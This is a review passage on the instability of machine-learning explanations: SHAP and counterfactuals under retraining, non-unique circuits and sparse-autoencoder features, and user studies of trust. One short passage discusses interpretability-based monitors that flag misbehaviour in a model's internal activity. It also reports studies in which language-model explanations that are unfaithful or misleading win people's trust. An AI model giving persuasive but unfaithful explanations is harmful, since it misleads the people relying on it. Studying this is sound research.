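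Training on more data sometimes makes models' explanations more consistent. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained good models on growing samples from five datasets and found that explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training cases. On three datasets, the explanations moved closer to a consensus as the sample grew. This is partly a result of the study's design, because the consensus was the average explanation of the same models at the largest sample size. On the German Credit dataset, explanations could also agree closely in small samples even though the models predicted poorly, so agreement alone doesn't show that the models have learned real patterns.

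### Interpretable models change too

An interpretable model's calculation can also change with retraining, so choosing such a model does not avoid the problem. *On the Stability of Interpretable Models* (Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2019) tested decision trees, rule sets and linear models by varying the features, the training cases and the choice of model. The paper concluded that the stability of such models needs to be assessed.

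Linear models did best in the comparison by Thackshanaramana because standard logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution for a given dataset and penalty. A new seed therefore makes no difference. In the breast cancer data, Bensmail found only one cluster of explanations when the penalty was fixed.

When the penalty varied, the explanations moved along a continuous path, so dividing them into two clusters, one for strong penalties and one for weak, is rather arbitrary. The variation still matters because developers routinely try several penalties and keep whichever predicts best. If another penalty predicts best on a slightly different test sample, the weights will change, and so will the reasons people receive.

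Decision trees can change more abruptly. If two features separate the training cases almost equally well, a few new records can change which one the tree uses first, and every later branch may then change. An applicant can follow either tree exactly and find faithful reasons for its decision, but those reasons may differ between the two trees.

### Did the explanations fail?

These experiments could mean that the explanations failed, since people in the same position received different reasons for the same decision, or that the explanations correctly reflected differences between the models. Brunet and colleagues accept that explanations may disagree because they are faithful, but still find the disagreement worrying for the people who receive them.

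The second reading is closer to the truth for their own experiment, because the SHAP scores used the same samples for every model, so any difference had to come from the models. The evidence is weaker for the language models. Their explainer depends on a network's internal layers, so two networks could in principle compute the same function and still get different word scores.

Even a correct report can exaggerate how much two models differ in practice. The lender's two formulas give nearly the same risk to every real applicant, because applicants with more credit lines usually have higher total limits. The formulas differ sharply only for unusual combinations, such as many credit lines with a low total limit. When SHAP fills in features independently, it runs the models on such combinations, so it reports a difference that hardly any applicant would encounter.

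The two readings have different implications for the applicant. If the explanations failed, at least one of the lender's two letters was wrong, and she has no reason to act on either until the lender finds out which. The lender should also repair or replace its explainer.

If the explanations were correct, both letters were true when she received them, and an explainer that always gives the same reason would only hide the change in the lender's rule. Her complaint is with the lender, which changed the rule without telling her. She may also have taken the January letter to mean that people with many credit lines are more likely to default. The letter gave her little reason to believe that, since an equally accurate model counts credit lines in her favour.

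Acting on the first letter could leave her worse off. Suppose she closes some accounts and raises the limits on the others, so that $L$ falls to 0.5 and $T$ stays at 1. The January model would put her risk at 0.25 and approve her, but the March model puts it at 1.25, higher than before, and refuses her. Ganesh and colleagues report that advice based on one good model often fails on another, which is a problem for any lender that updates its model regularly. Brunet and colleagues add that explanations may be of little value, or even harmful, without some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use.

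If she closes accounts and lets her total limit fall as a result, so that $L$ and $T$ are both 0.5, both models predict a risk of 0.5 and approve her. Advice to reduce the two together would still have been valid after the update, although the separate reasons were not.

A real update usually brings new data as well as a new seed. Her reasons may have changed because borrowers now behave differently, and the new letter would then contain real information. The lender can check this by retraining several times on the old data with different seeds. If her reasons vary as much between those models as they did between January and March, the new data probably didn't cause the change.

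## Experiments on explanations of a network's internal workings

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish two models that always give the same outputs but calculate them differently. A researcher with access to a neural network's internals can also read every number the network computes on the way to its output, change any of those numbers, and see what happens. Perhaps this extra evidence rules out all but one explanation.

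Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have mostly tested this on two kinds of explanation, circuits and sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a set of neurons and connections in a network, including at least one path from input to output, that supposedly carries out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to re-express the activity at one point in a model as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. People then try to work out what each feature stands for.

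### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues worked with networks so small that they could test nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A full explanation must identify the simpler logical steps that produce the answer and the neurons that carry them out. They tried two search strategies that researchers also use on large models.

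One strategy, "where-then-what", is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues cut the network down to each possible circuit and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every neuron in each of these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A label is valid if some cut-off divides the neuron's activity into "on" and "off" values that match the gate's output. There were an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total for a network with seven neurons.

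A second XOR network of the same design shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, the neuron is on unless both inputs are 1, so it can be labeled NAND. With a cut-off of 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, so it can be labeled NOR. Both labels fit the neuron's behavior on every input, and each goes with different labels for the later neurons.

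Other interpretations of the same circuit barely differ. One pair differs only in the label on the output neuron, which receives signals from two neurons, P and Q. The labels are "not P" and "Q and not P", which disagree only when P and Q are both off, and no input to the network turns both off. The huge totals therefore exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, although an experimenter could tell these two apart by forcing P and Q off.

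The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. Experimenters test each mapping of steps to neurons with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input but replace the activity of the chosen neurons with the activity those neurons had on another input. A mapping is perfect if the algorithm correctly predicts the resulting output for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the first network, yet they found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

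Interventions rule out many explanations, but they did not leave a unique one for the second network. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 ways of writing XOR within a fixed depth on that network, and only four passed, with 12 perfect mappings in total. The circuit-first search had produced 114,230 interpretations of the same network, though some of the difference arises because that search allowed more kinds of gate.

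Among networks with at least one valid explanation, increasing the hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first totals are too low because Méloux and colleagues had time to test only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

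The implications for large models are less clear. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to get right. More demanding tasks may leave fewer valid explanations, and the number did fall when one network had to compute up to four different gates at once. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

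### Two copies of one signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a much simpler example that shows why uniqueness fails and what restores it. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is $Y = A \text{ or } B$, so $Y$ always equals $X$.

We can keep or leave out each of the two components, which gives four candidate circuits. Leaving a component out means fixing it at 0, so later attempts to change it have no effect. The table compares each circuit with the full network.

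| | Output in normal use | Output with $A$ forced to 1 | Output with $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full network** | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Keep $A$ only | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |
| Keep $B$ only | $X$ | $X$ | 1 |
| Keep both | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Keep neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In normal use, three of the four circuits match the network perfectly. A common rule is to choose the smallest such circuit, but here $A$ alone and $B$ alone are tied for smallest. Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

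Intervening on single components does identify a single circuit. If we force $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ still outputs 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit with both components passes every test, and we would have rejected it at the start if we had preferred small circuits.

This example is unusually easy because it has only four candidates and we know which interventions to try. Forcing $A$ to 1 amounts to an interchange intervention, since 1 is the value $A$ would take if $X$ were 1. All 159 mappings of the XOR network had already passed such tests, so interventions can restore uniqueness, but a given set of them may not.

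Large models do contain backups like $A$ and $B$. Disabling an apparently important component of a language model sometimes hardly changes the model's behaviour, because other components compensate. Researchers call this the hydra effect. Some backups may matter only in certain contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to choose interventions that would expose them.

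### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, so they estimate how important each connection is and keep the most important ones. To study verb agreement, for example, they might run the model on "The book on the table" and on "The books on the table". They then replace one connection's activity in the first run with its activity in the second, and measure how far the model's preference for a singular verb falls. Doing this for every connection and prompt is slow, so most researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients.

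*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the resulting circuits vary on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, even exact measurements of a connection's importance varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With the fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

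They then drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts and repeated the whole search on each sample. They scored overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, about what two circuits of 100 connections each would score if they shared 72.

The choice of settings could matter even more. On a task about naming a later year, two reasonable configurations found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in one of the Llama models. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts. They are therefore competing explanations, with neither clearly more accurate.

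The other two tasks are weaker evidence of rival explanations, because the circuits for the same Llama model disagreed with it on roughly 70% to 80% of prompts. If none of the circuits reproduces the model's behaviour, their differences mainly show that the search failed. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally correct, since some of it could be noise that more data or a better method would remove.

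Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduced a method that removed some of this variation. Suppose that a connection's activity rises by 0.9 while the output is changing at a rate of 2 per unit of activity, and by another 0.1 while the rate is 0. The usual method multiplies the total rise by the average rate, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. The new method multiplies each rise by its own rate, which gives the connection's actual contribution, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. When they repeated the search on different samples of prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped at least about as much as the usual method's, and often more.

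Wu and colleagues also found variation that even a better method should not remove. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The model seems to use different parts for differently worded sentences, so these circuits are not competing explanations, and it is a mistake to expect one circuit for the whole task.

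This is hard to reconcile with the average overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing prompts. One possible reason for the difference is that Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole sets of prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the verb-agreement task, although Wu and colleagues saw the same dependence on templates in the other two tasks.

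### Features that depend on the random seed

Some researchers have hoped to use sparse autoencoders to list all the features a model uses, which raises the question of whether such a list is unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values.

For each feature, the autoencoder uses one direction to detect it and another to rebuild the model's activity. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features of two autoencoders twice, once for each kind of direction, to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0.7 means they are about 45 degrees apart.

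Autoencoders for a part of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Those for the much smaller model Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. After nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. So a single autoencoder is likely to miss features that another training run would have found.

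Even a feature that recurs may not be a basic unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger autoencoders contained information missing from smaller ones, so the list of features depends on the chosen autoencoder size.

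The disagreement may be less serious than these figures suggest. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that unstable features carry little of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity, and that they lie in small groups of directions that do recur from run to run. Different runs may therefore be using different features to describe the same underlying structure.

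### Making autoencoders agree

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have given up on consistent features too soon. Its experiments on Pythia-160M used TopK autoencoders, which describe each piece of text with only the $k$ most active features, and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features.

This result is compatible with the 30% for Llama 3 8B, because the two numbers measure different things. An average of 0.80 could mean that 80% of features match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every pair has a similarity of 0.80. Song and colleagues also used a smaller model and about 16,000 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders agree more. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to what is achievable than to what users ordinarily get.

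The average combines very different results for common and rare features. Features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens (words or parts of words) had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. This matters if someone is looking for a feature that represents a rare kind of misbehaviour.

Song and colleagues also explain when different training runs should be able to agree. The features are unique, apart from their order and scale, if every piece of activity is a sum of at most $k$ features, no two such sums coincide, the data are varied enough and the autoencoder rebuilds the activity perfectly. On artificial data that nearly met these conditions, TopK autoencoders recovered the true features with a similarity of 0.97. When the autoencoders had twice as many features as the data required, each run still found the true ones fairly well (0.95), but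 the runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because there were several good ways to use the spare features.

An autoencoder can score well on ordinary measures of quality even when few of its features match those of another autoencoder. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, an autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

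The value of $k$ can also greatly affect how many features recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70m for each of three values of $k$. About 64% of features recurred in all three runs with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and only 3% with $k = 256$. Most features at $k = 256$ were rarely or never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% recurred.

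Lim and colleagues could largely predict from a single run's statistics which features would recur in other runs. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Such predictions could let users flag doubtful features without more training runs.

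A further difficulty is that two autoencoders can have identical features and still use them differently, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves in general form. Suppose both have features for north, east and north-east. One might describe a north-easterly movement as "north plus east" and the other as "north-east". Both descriptions would be exact, but they would give a user different accounts of which features were active.

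They tried to solve this with three changes, each added to the one before. They let features take negative values, so that one feature can stand for both a direction and its opposite. They penalized overlap between features that are likely to be active together. Finally, they chose the active features with a more powerful five-step calculation instead of a one-step one. The table shows how well separate runs agreed on the features and on which features were active. A score of 1 is perfect agreement.

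| Autoencoder | Features, artificial data | Active features, artificial data | Features, Pythia-160M | Active features, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| And with the penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| And with the five-step choice | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full version was almost perfectly consistent on artificial data but slightly less consistent than the standard autoencoder on the real language model, where allowing negative values gave the most consistent results. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full version's lower consistency to the training process, since it rebuilt the activity most accurately. They may be right, but the artificial data came from a fixed list of true features, and we don't know whether a language model's activity comes from such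 a list.

### Whether useful explanations are enough

The pragmatic reply is that none of this matters much if explanations help people predict and control a model. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not as a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't find basic units choose the autoencoder size that suits their task.

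Whether rival explanations are equally useful depends on the task. In the network with two copies of $X$, someone who believes that only $A$ carries the signal will predict every output correctly. But if she disables $A$ to stop the behaviour, nothing will change, because $B$ still works. To control the behaviour, she needs the explanation that includes both. Wu and colleagues have a similar worry that an engineer who adjusts a language model's circuit for familiar sentence templates can't be sure what will happen with a new template.

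Song and colleagues add that unstable features create extra work even for pragmatists. Researchers spend a lot of effort working out what features mean, and they have to start again if the next autoencoder has different ones. Circuits described in terms of those features are also hard for others to check.

Usefulness also needs a fair test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity, can mislead in a similar way. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from what probes achieved on copies of BERT with random weights. The probes were therefore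 poor evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, even though they were somewhat useful for classifying reviews.

For some jobs, a useful explanation is enough. Suppose engineers build a monitor that interprets a model's internal activity and raises an alarm at signs of misbehaviour. They can judge it by how much misbehaviour it catches and how many false alarms it raises. If two monitors did equally well on both measures but described the same activity differently, either would be fine for catching misbehaviour. But an investigator who wanted to know why the model had misbehaved, and what to change to prevent a repeat, would still have to find out which description was right.

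## Studies of how people respond to unstable and multiple explanations

Computational experiments measure how often explanations change, but not whether people mind. The argument for uniqueness ends with the claim that users who keep getting the same explanation come to trust it and are right to. To test this claim, an experiment has to vary stability while keeping everything else the same, including the model's accuracy and the correctness of its explanations, and very few experiments come close to doing so.

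### Explanations that settle on the right rule

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), 17 undergraduates on a deep learning course followed a classifier as it learned to sort 3-by-3 black-and-white images. The students knew the correct rule, which was that an image is positive if its two top corners are white. In each of three sessions, the classifier labelled five images, getting the first three wrong and the last two right, and an annotator supplied the correct labels.

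One session had no explanations. In another, the program highlighted the two pixels that mattered most to the classifier, and from the fourth image on these were the top corners. In the last, the highlighted pixels never settled on the top corners. The table shows how many students answered "yes" to each question.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations settled on the rule | Explanations did not settle |
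|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 65% (11) | 76% (13) | 29% (5) |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% (6) | 65% (11) | 12% (2) |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82% (14) | 71% (12) | 41% (7) |

The images and labels were the same in every session, so the explanations probably caused most of the differences. However, the same students attended all three sessions, and earlier sessions may have influenced later answers. The numbers are also small, with the rise from 35% to 65% representing a difference of five students.

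These results fit the claim that stable explanations earn trust, but they fit the simpler claim that correct explanations earn trust just as well, because the students could see that the explanations that settled were also correct. If the program had highlighted the two bottom corners all five times, the explanations would have been stable, but the students would probably have decided that the classifier had learned the wrong rule. Teso and Kersting did not include such a session.

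These studies show that people can use explanations to decide not to trust a model. When the explanations kept changing, most students doubted the classifier even though its last two labels were right, and fewer of them wanted to test it further. This was a reasonable response to what they had seen.

### Explanations that change after an update

The closest later test is Wang and Yin's *Watch Out for Updates* (2023). They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make a series of decisions with a model's help, and updated the model partway through. Everyone saw the same explanations before the update. Afterwards, every group got the same recommendations, but how closely the new explanations resembled the old ones differed between groups. This varied the stability of the explanations while keeping the model's accuracy fixed.

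Wang and Yin saw reasons to expect either result. A very different explanation might disrupt people's understanding of how the model works and so reduce their trust. But novices often expect an update to improve a model, so they might take a big change in the explanations as a sign of a big improvement.

In one experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, which most people know little about. In the other, they predicted whether borrowers would default, which most people have some ideas about. One version of the loan experiment used old explanations that clashed with common knowledge, so the explanations that changed most were also the more sensible ones. The other version started with sensible explanations, and the ones that changed most were less sensible.

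Participants noticed the changes in both experiments, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people followed the recommendations. In the loan experiment, participants' reported trust and satisfaction rose or fell with how well the new explanations fitted common knowledge.

This counts against the idea that people dislike instability as such. If trust depends on how well explanations fit common knowledge, a large change can raise trust as easily as lower it. Part of the effect seemed to come from beliefs about accuracy, since people thought the model had become more accurate when the new explanations seemed more sensible. All the groups received the same recommendations, so the model's performance did not justify the difference.

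Failing to find an effect on reliance does not prove that there is none. Wang and Yin also acknowledge that they simplified both the explanations and the updates, which made the changes easy to see. Changes in a model's mistakes seem to matter more. Wang and Yin cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people made significantly worse decisions after an update made the model fail on cases it used to get right.

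The participants were also using the model as an adviser, and nobody was making decisions about them. Bove and colleagues suggest that people may take unstable explanations as proof that a system is unfair and reject it altogether. This reaction seems more likely from someone like Alice, the credit applicant whose two SHAP explanations shared no top reason. Neither experiment showed anyone two conflicting explanations of one decision by an unchanged model.

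A better test would have four groups, all using equally accurate models. Two groups would get correct explanations and two would get wrong ones. In each pair, one group would get the same explanation when they asked again, and the other would get a different one. If people trusted stable explanations more even when the explanations were wrong, stability would be increasing trust whether or not that trust was warranted.

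### An explanation from a model that disagrees

Researchers have done more work on showing people several explanations at once. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to decide whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The fake ones came from paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. Each person judged the same 20 reviews with advice from a model that was wrong about 8 of them. The researchers chose only reviews on which a second model disagreed with the first.

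They randomly assigned people to four groups of about 45, which saw:

- the first model's prediction alone
- the prediction with the words that supported it, as identified by LIME
- the same, plus the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- the prediction with the words that the first model counted for and against it

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the 8 wrong predictions that a person agreed with. People who saw the second model's view relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw one supporting explanation (p < 0.001) or one model's evidence for and against (p = 0.009), so the extra information was not the only cause. The people who saw the second model's view also reported the lowest trust of the four groups. Contrary to what the researchers expected, a single explanation did not make people agree with wrong predictions more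 often than no explanation did.

Another 45 people judged the reviews without any AI advice. They were right 61% of the time, and their agreement with the first model was 0.115 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher, at 0.34, when people saw a single explanation, but returned to about the no-advice level when they also saw the second model's advice. The conflicting advice seems to have mostly cancelled the first model's influence.

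Reingold and colleagues stress that the dissent did not significantly reduce accuracy, but it did not significantly improve it either. If a participant gains two right answers by rejecting two of the model's wrong predictions, but her total stays the same, she must have lost two by rejecting predictions that were right. Visser and colleagues point out that lowering people's general willingness to rely on a system reduces overtrust but increases disuse. To avoid both, people need to recognise the particular cases where relying on it would be a mistake.

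This test gave them little chance to do better. On these reviews, the first model was right 60% of the time, about as often as people without help. The second model was right only when the first was wrong, which was 40% of the time. Reingold and colleagues suggest that a stronger model might have left more room for improvement.

It is also unclear how much the second model's explanation contributed to people's caution, because no group saw that model's prediction without it. Learning that another model disagreed might have been enough to make people cautious. The result may also not apply when a lender's models all reject an applicant but their explanations differ. The conflict would give the applicant reason to doubt the explanations but not the decision. She might find it no easier to resolve than the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues did.

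### Sets and ranges of counterfactuals

Several counterfactuals can all be true at once, so showing more than one doesn't necessarily create a conflict, but people may find them confusing. Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, designed an interface to help people compare several counterfactuals and tested it in a user study. Participants' answers to open questions tentatively suggested that the comparison features improved their understanding. Better presentation may therefore reduce the confusion, but people who understand a model better won't necessarily trust it more.

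Ranges are another way to show many counterfactuals. A single counterfactual might be that a model would have valued a house at €50,000 less if its living area were 90 square metres. A range might show that any area from 85 to 95 square metres would have had this effect. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges with single counterfactuals, SHAP scores and no explanation. The 236 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help.

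Each participant went through three stages. In the first, they saw 20 houses with the model's prediction, plus an explanation unless they were in the control group, and then estimated the true price. In the second, they saw 20 more houses and guessed both the price and the model's prediction. In the third, they chose for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it, which measured how much they relied on the model. Better estimates raised their chance of winning a £50 gift card, so they had an incentive to choose well.

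In the first stage, people who saw ranges made errors about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than the control group's on the study's transformed scale. Errors were about 0.12 smaller with single counterfactuals and about 0.10 smaller with SHAP scores, but neither effect was statistically significant. No type of explanation made people significantly better at guessing the model's predictions in the second stage.

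In the third stage, only the group that had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the control group. The estimated effect was 3.99 on the log-odds scale, which would raise a person's rate of choosing the model from 50% to about 98%. This estimate is probably not a good guide to the average effect, because the statistical model allows each participant a different starting tendency, and the estimate can become very large if many people choose the model nearly always or nearly never. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of each house's ten features, and people in all groups then chose the model most of the time.

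Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, which goes further than their results show. The evidence that ranges beat single counterfactuals is weaker than the evidence that they beat no explanation. In the first stage, 0.16 and 0.12 are close, and the study found no significant difference between the types of explanation. One type can differ significantly from no explanation while another falls just short of significance, even when the two types don't differ significantly from each other.

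The extra reliance may have helped, since people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves. But Röber and colleagues used only one model and did not vary its accuracy, so they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the trust was warranted. If ranges would make people rely just as much on an inaccurate model, ranges would be persuasive without helping people judge the model.

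### Whether people notice poor explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the model and the explanation. They recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid responses. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with advice from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The worst classifier was a copy of the best one, trained on reversed labels.

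Some participants saw tweets with the words that had determined the classification highlighted, typically four per tweet. When the researchers gave a classifier only those words, it chose the same label for at least 97% of texts. Other participants saw randomly chosen words highlighted, and a third group saw no highlighting. The first three columns of figures show average scores on a trust questionnaire. The last three show how often people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their chances to do so.

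| Classifier accuracy | Trust: faithful | Trust: random | Trust: none | Misled: faithful | Misled: random | Misled: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7% | 7% | 9% |

People's reported trust varied much more with the classifier's accuracy than with the explanations. No explanation made people trust a classifier more than they did without one. Faithfulness made a clear difference only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, where random words lowered trust and faithful ones did not. People did not trust the worst classifier, whichever explanation they saw.

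People's behaviour did not always match the trust they reported. With the best classifier, people who saw no explanation reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong. Faithful explanations lowered reported trust and made people more likely to be misled. These results are uncertain because the best classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets and each group had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues say their measure of behaviour needs validating.

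Random words are also easy to recognize as an unfaithful explanation because they often look like nonsense, while an unfaithful explanation that sounds right is harder to notice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a language model's responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

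*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how much people trust wrong answers that come with fluent explanations. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

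People relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they relied mainly on what they already knew, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The first comparison probably makes people look worse at spotting errors than they were. Someone who recognised a wrong answer from her own knowledge would tend to give that knowledge as her reason, so her low rating would not count among the explanation-based ratings. Still, the two pairs of averages suggest that the explanations gave people almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

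A wrong explanation can do harm even when the answer is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) studies this situation and points out that people may need to do the task themselves later, for example after an AI system has taught them. It therefore examines how incorrect explanations affect people after the AI's help has ended. Measures of trust in each answer would miss these effects.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

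To find out whether trust is warranted, we need to compare how people respond when the model is right with how they respond when it is wrong. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) made an early comparison. When people could see the model's confidence, they trusted it more in cases where its confidence was high. Explanations of individual predictions had no such effect, and if anything people's predictions were slightly less accurate with them.

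*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people followed the AI over their own intuition. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who saw written explanations did so 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations were convincing but barely helped these people tell when the AI was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they followed the AI less often and more selectively. Bar charts worked badly even for experienced people, who followed the AI more often when it was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

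Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model, DeepSeek R1. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave them difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted participants who could understand the explanations but usually could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

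One group saw only the answers. A second saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. One group's explanations gave reasons for the answer, and the other's gave reasons both for and against it. The last column of the table subtracts the second figure from the first, so a higher number means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

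| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help. Their figures support only part of this. The full trace made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so by this measure it helped as much as the two-sided arguments did. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was just four percentage points or so. People who saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those they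 accepted, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% for people who saw both sides.

One advantage of the two-sided arguments is that people accepted the fewest wrong answers with them. This matters if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it might be in medicine. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so an acceptance rate could easily be off by five points by chance. Even the 15-point gap between the highest and lowest figures in the last column is only about one and a half standard errors.

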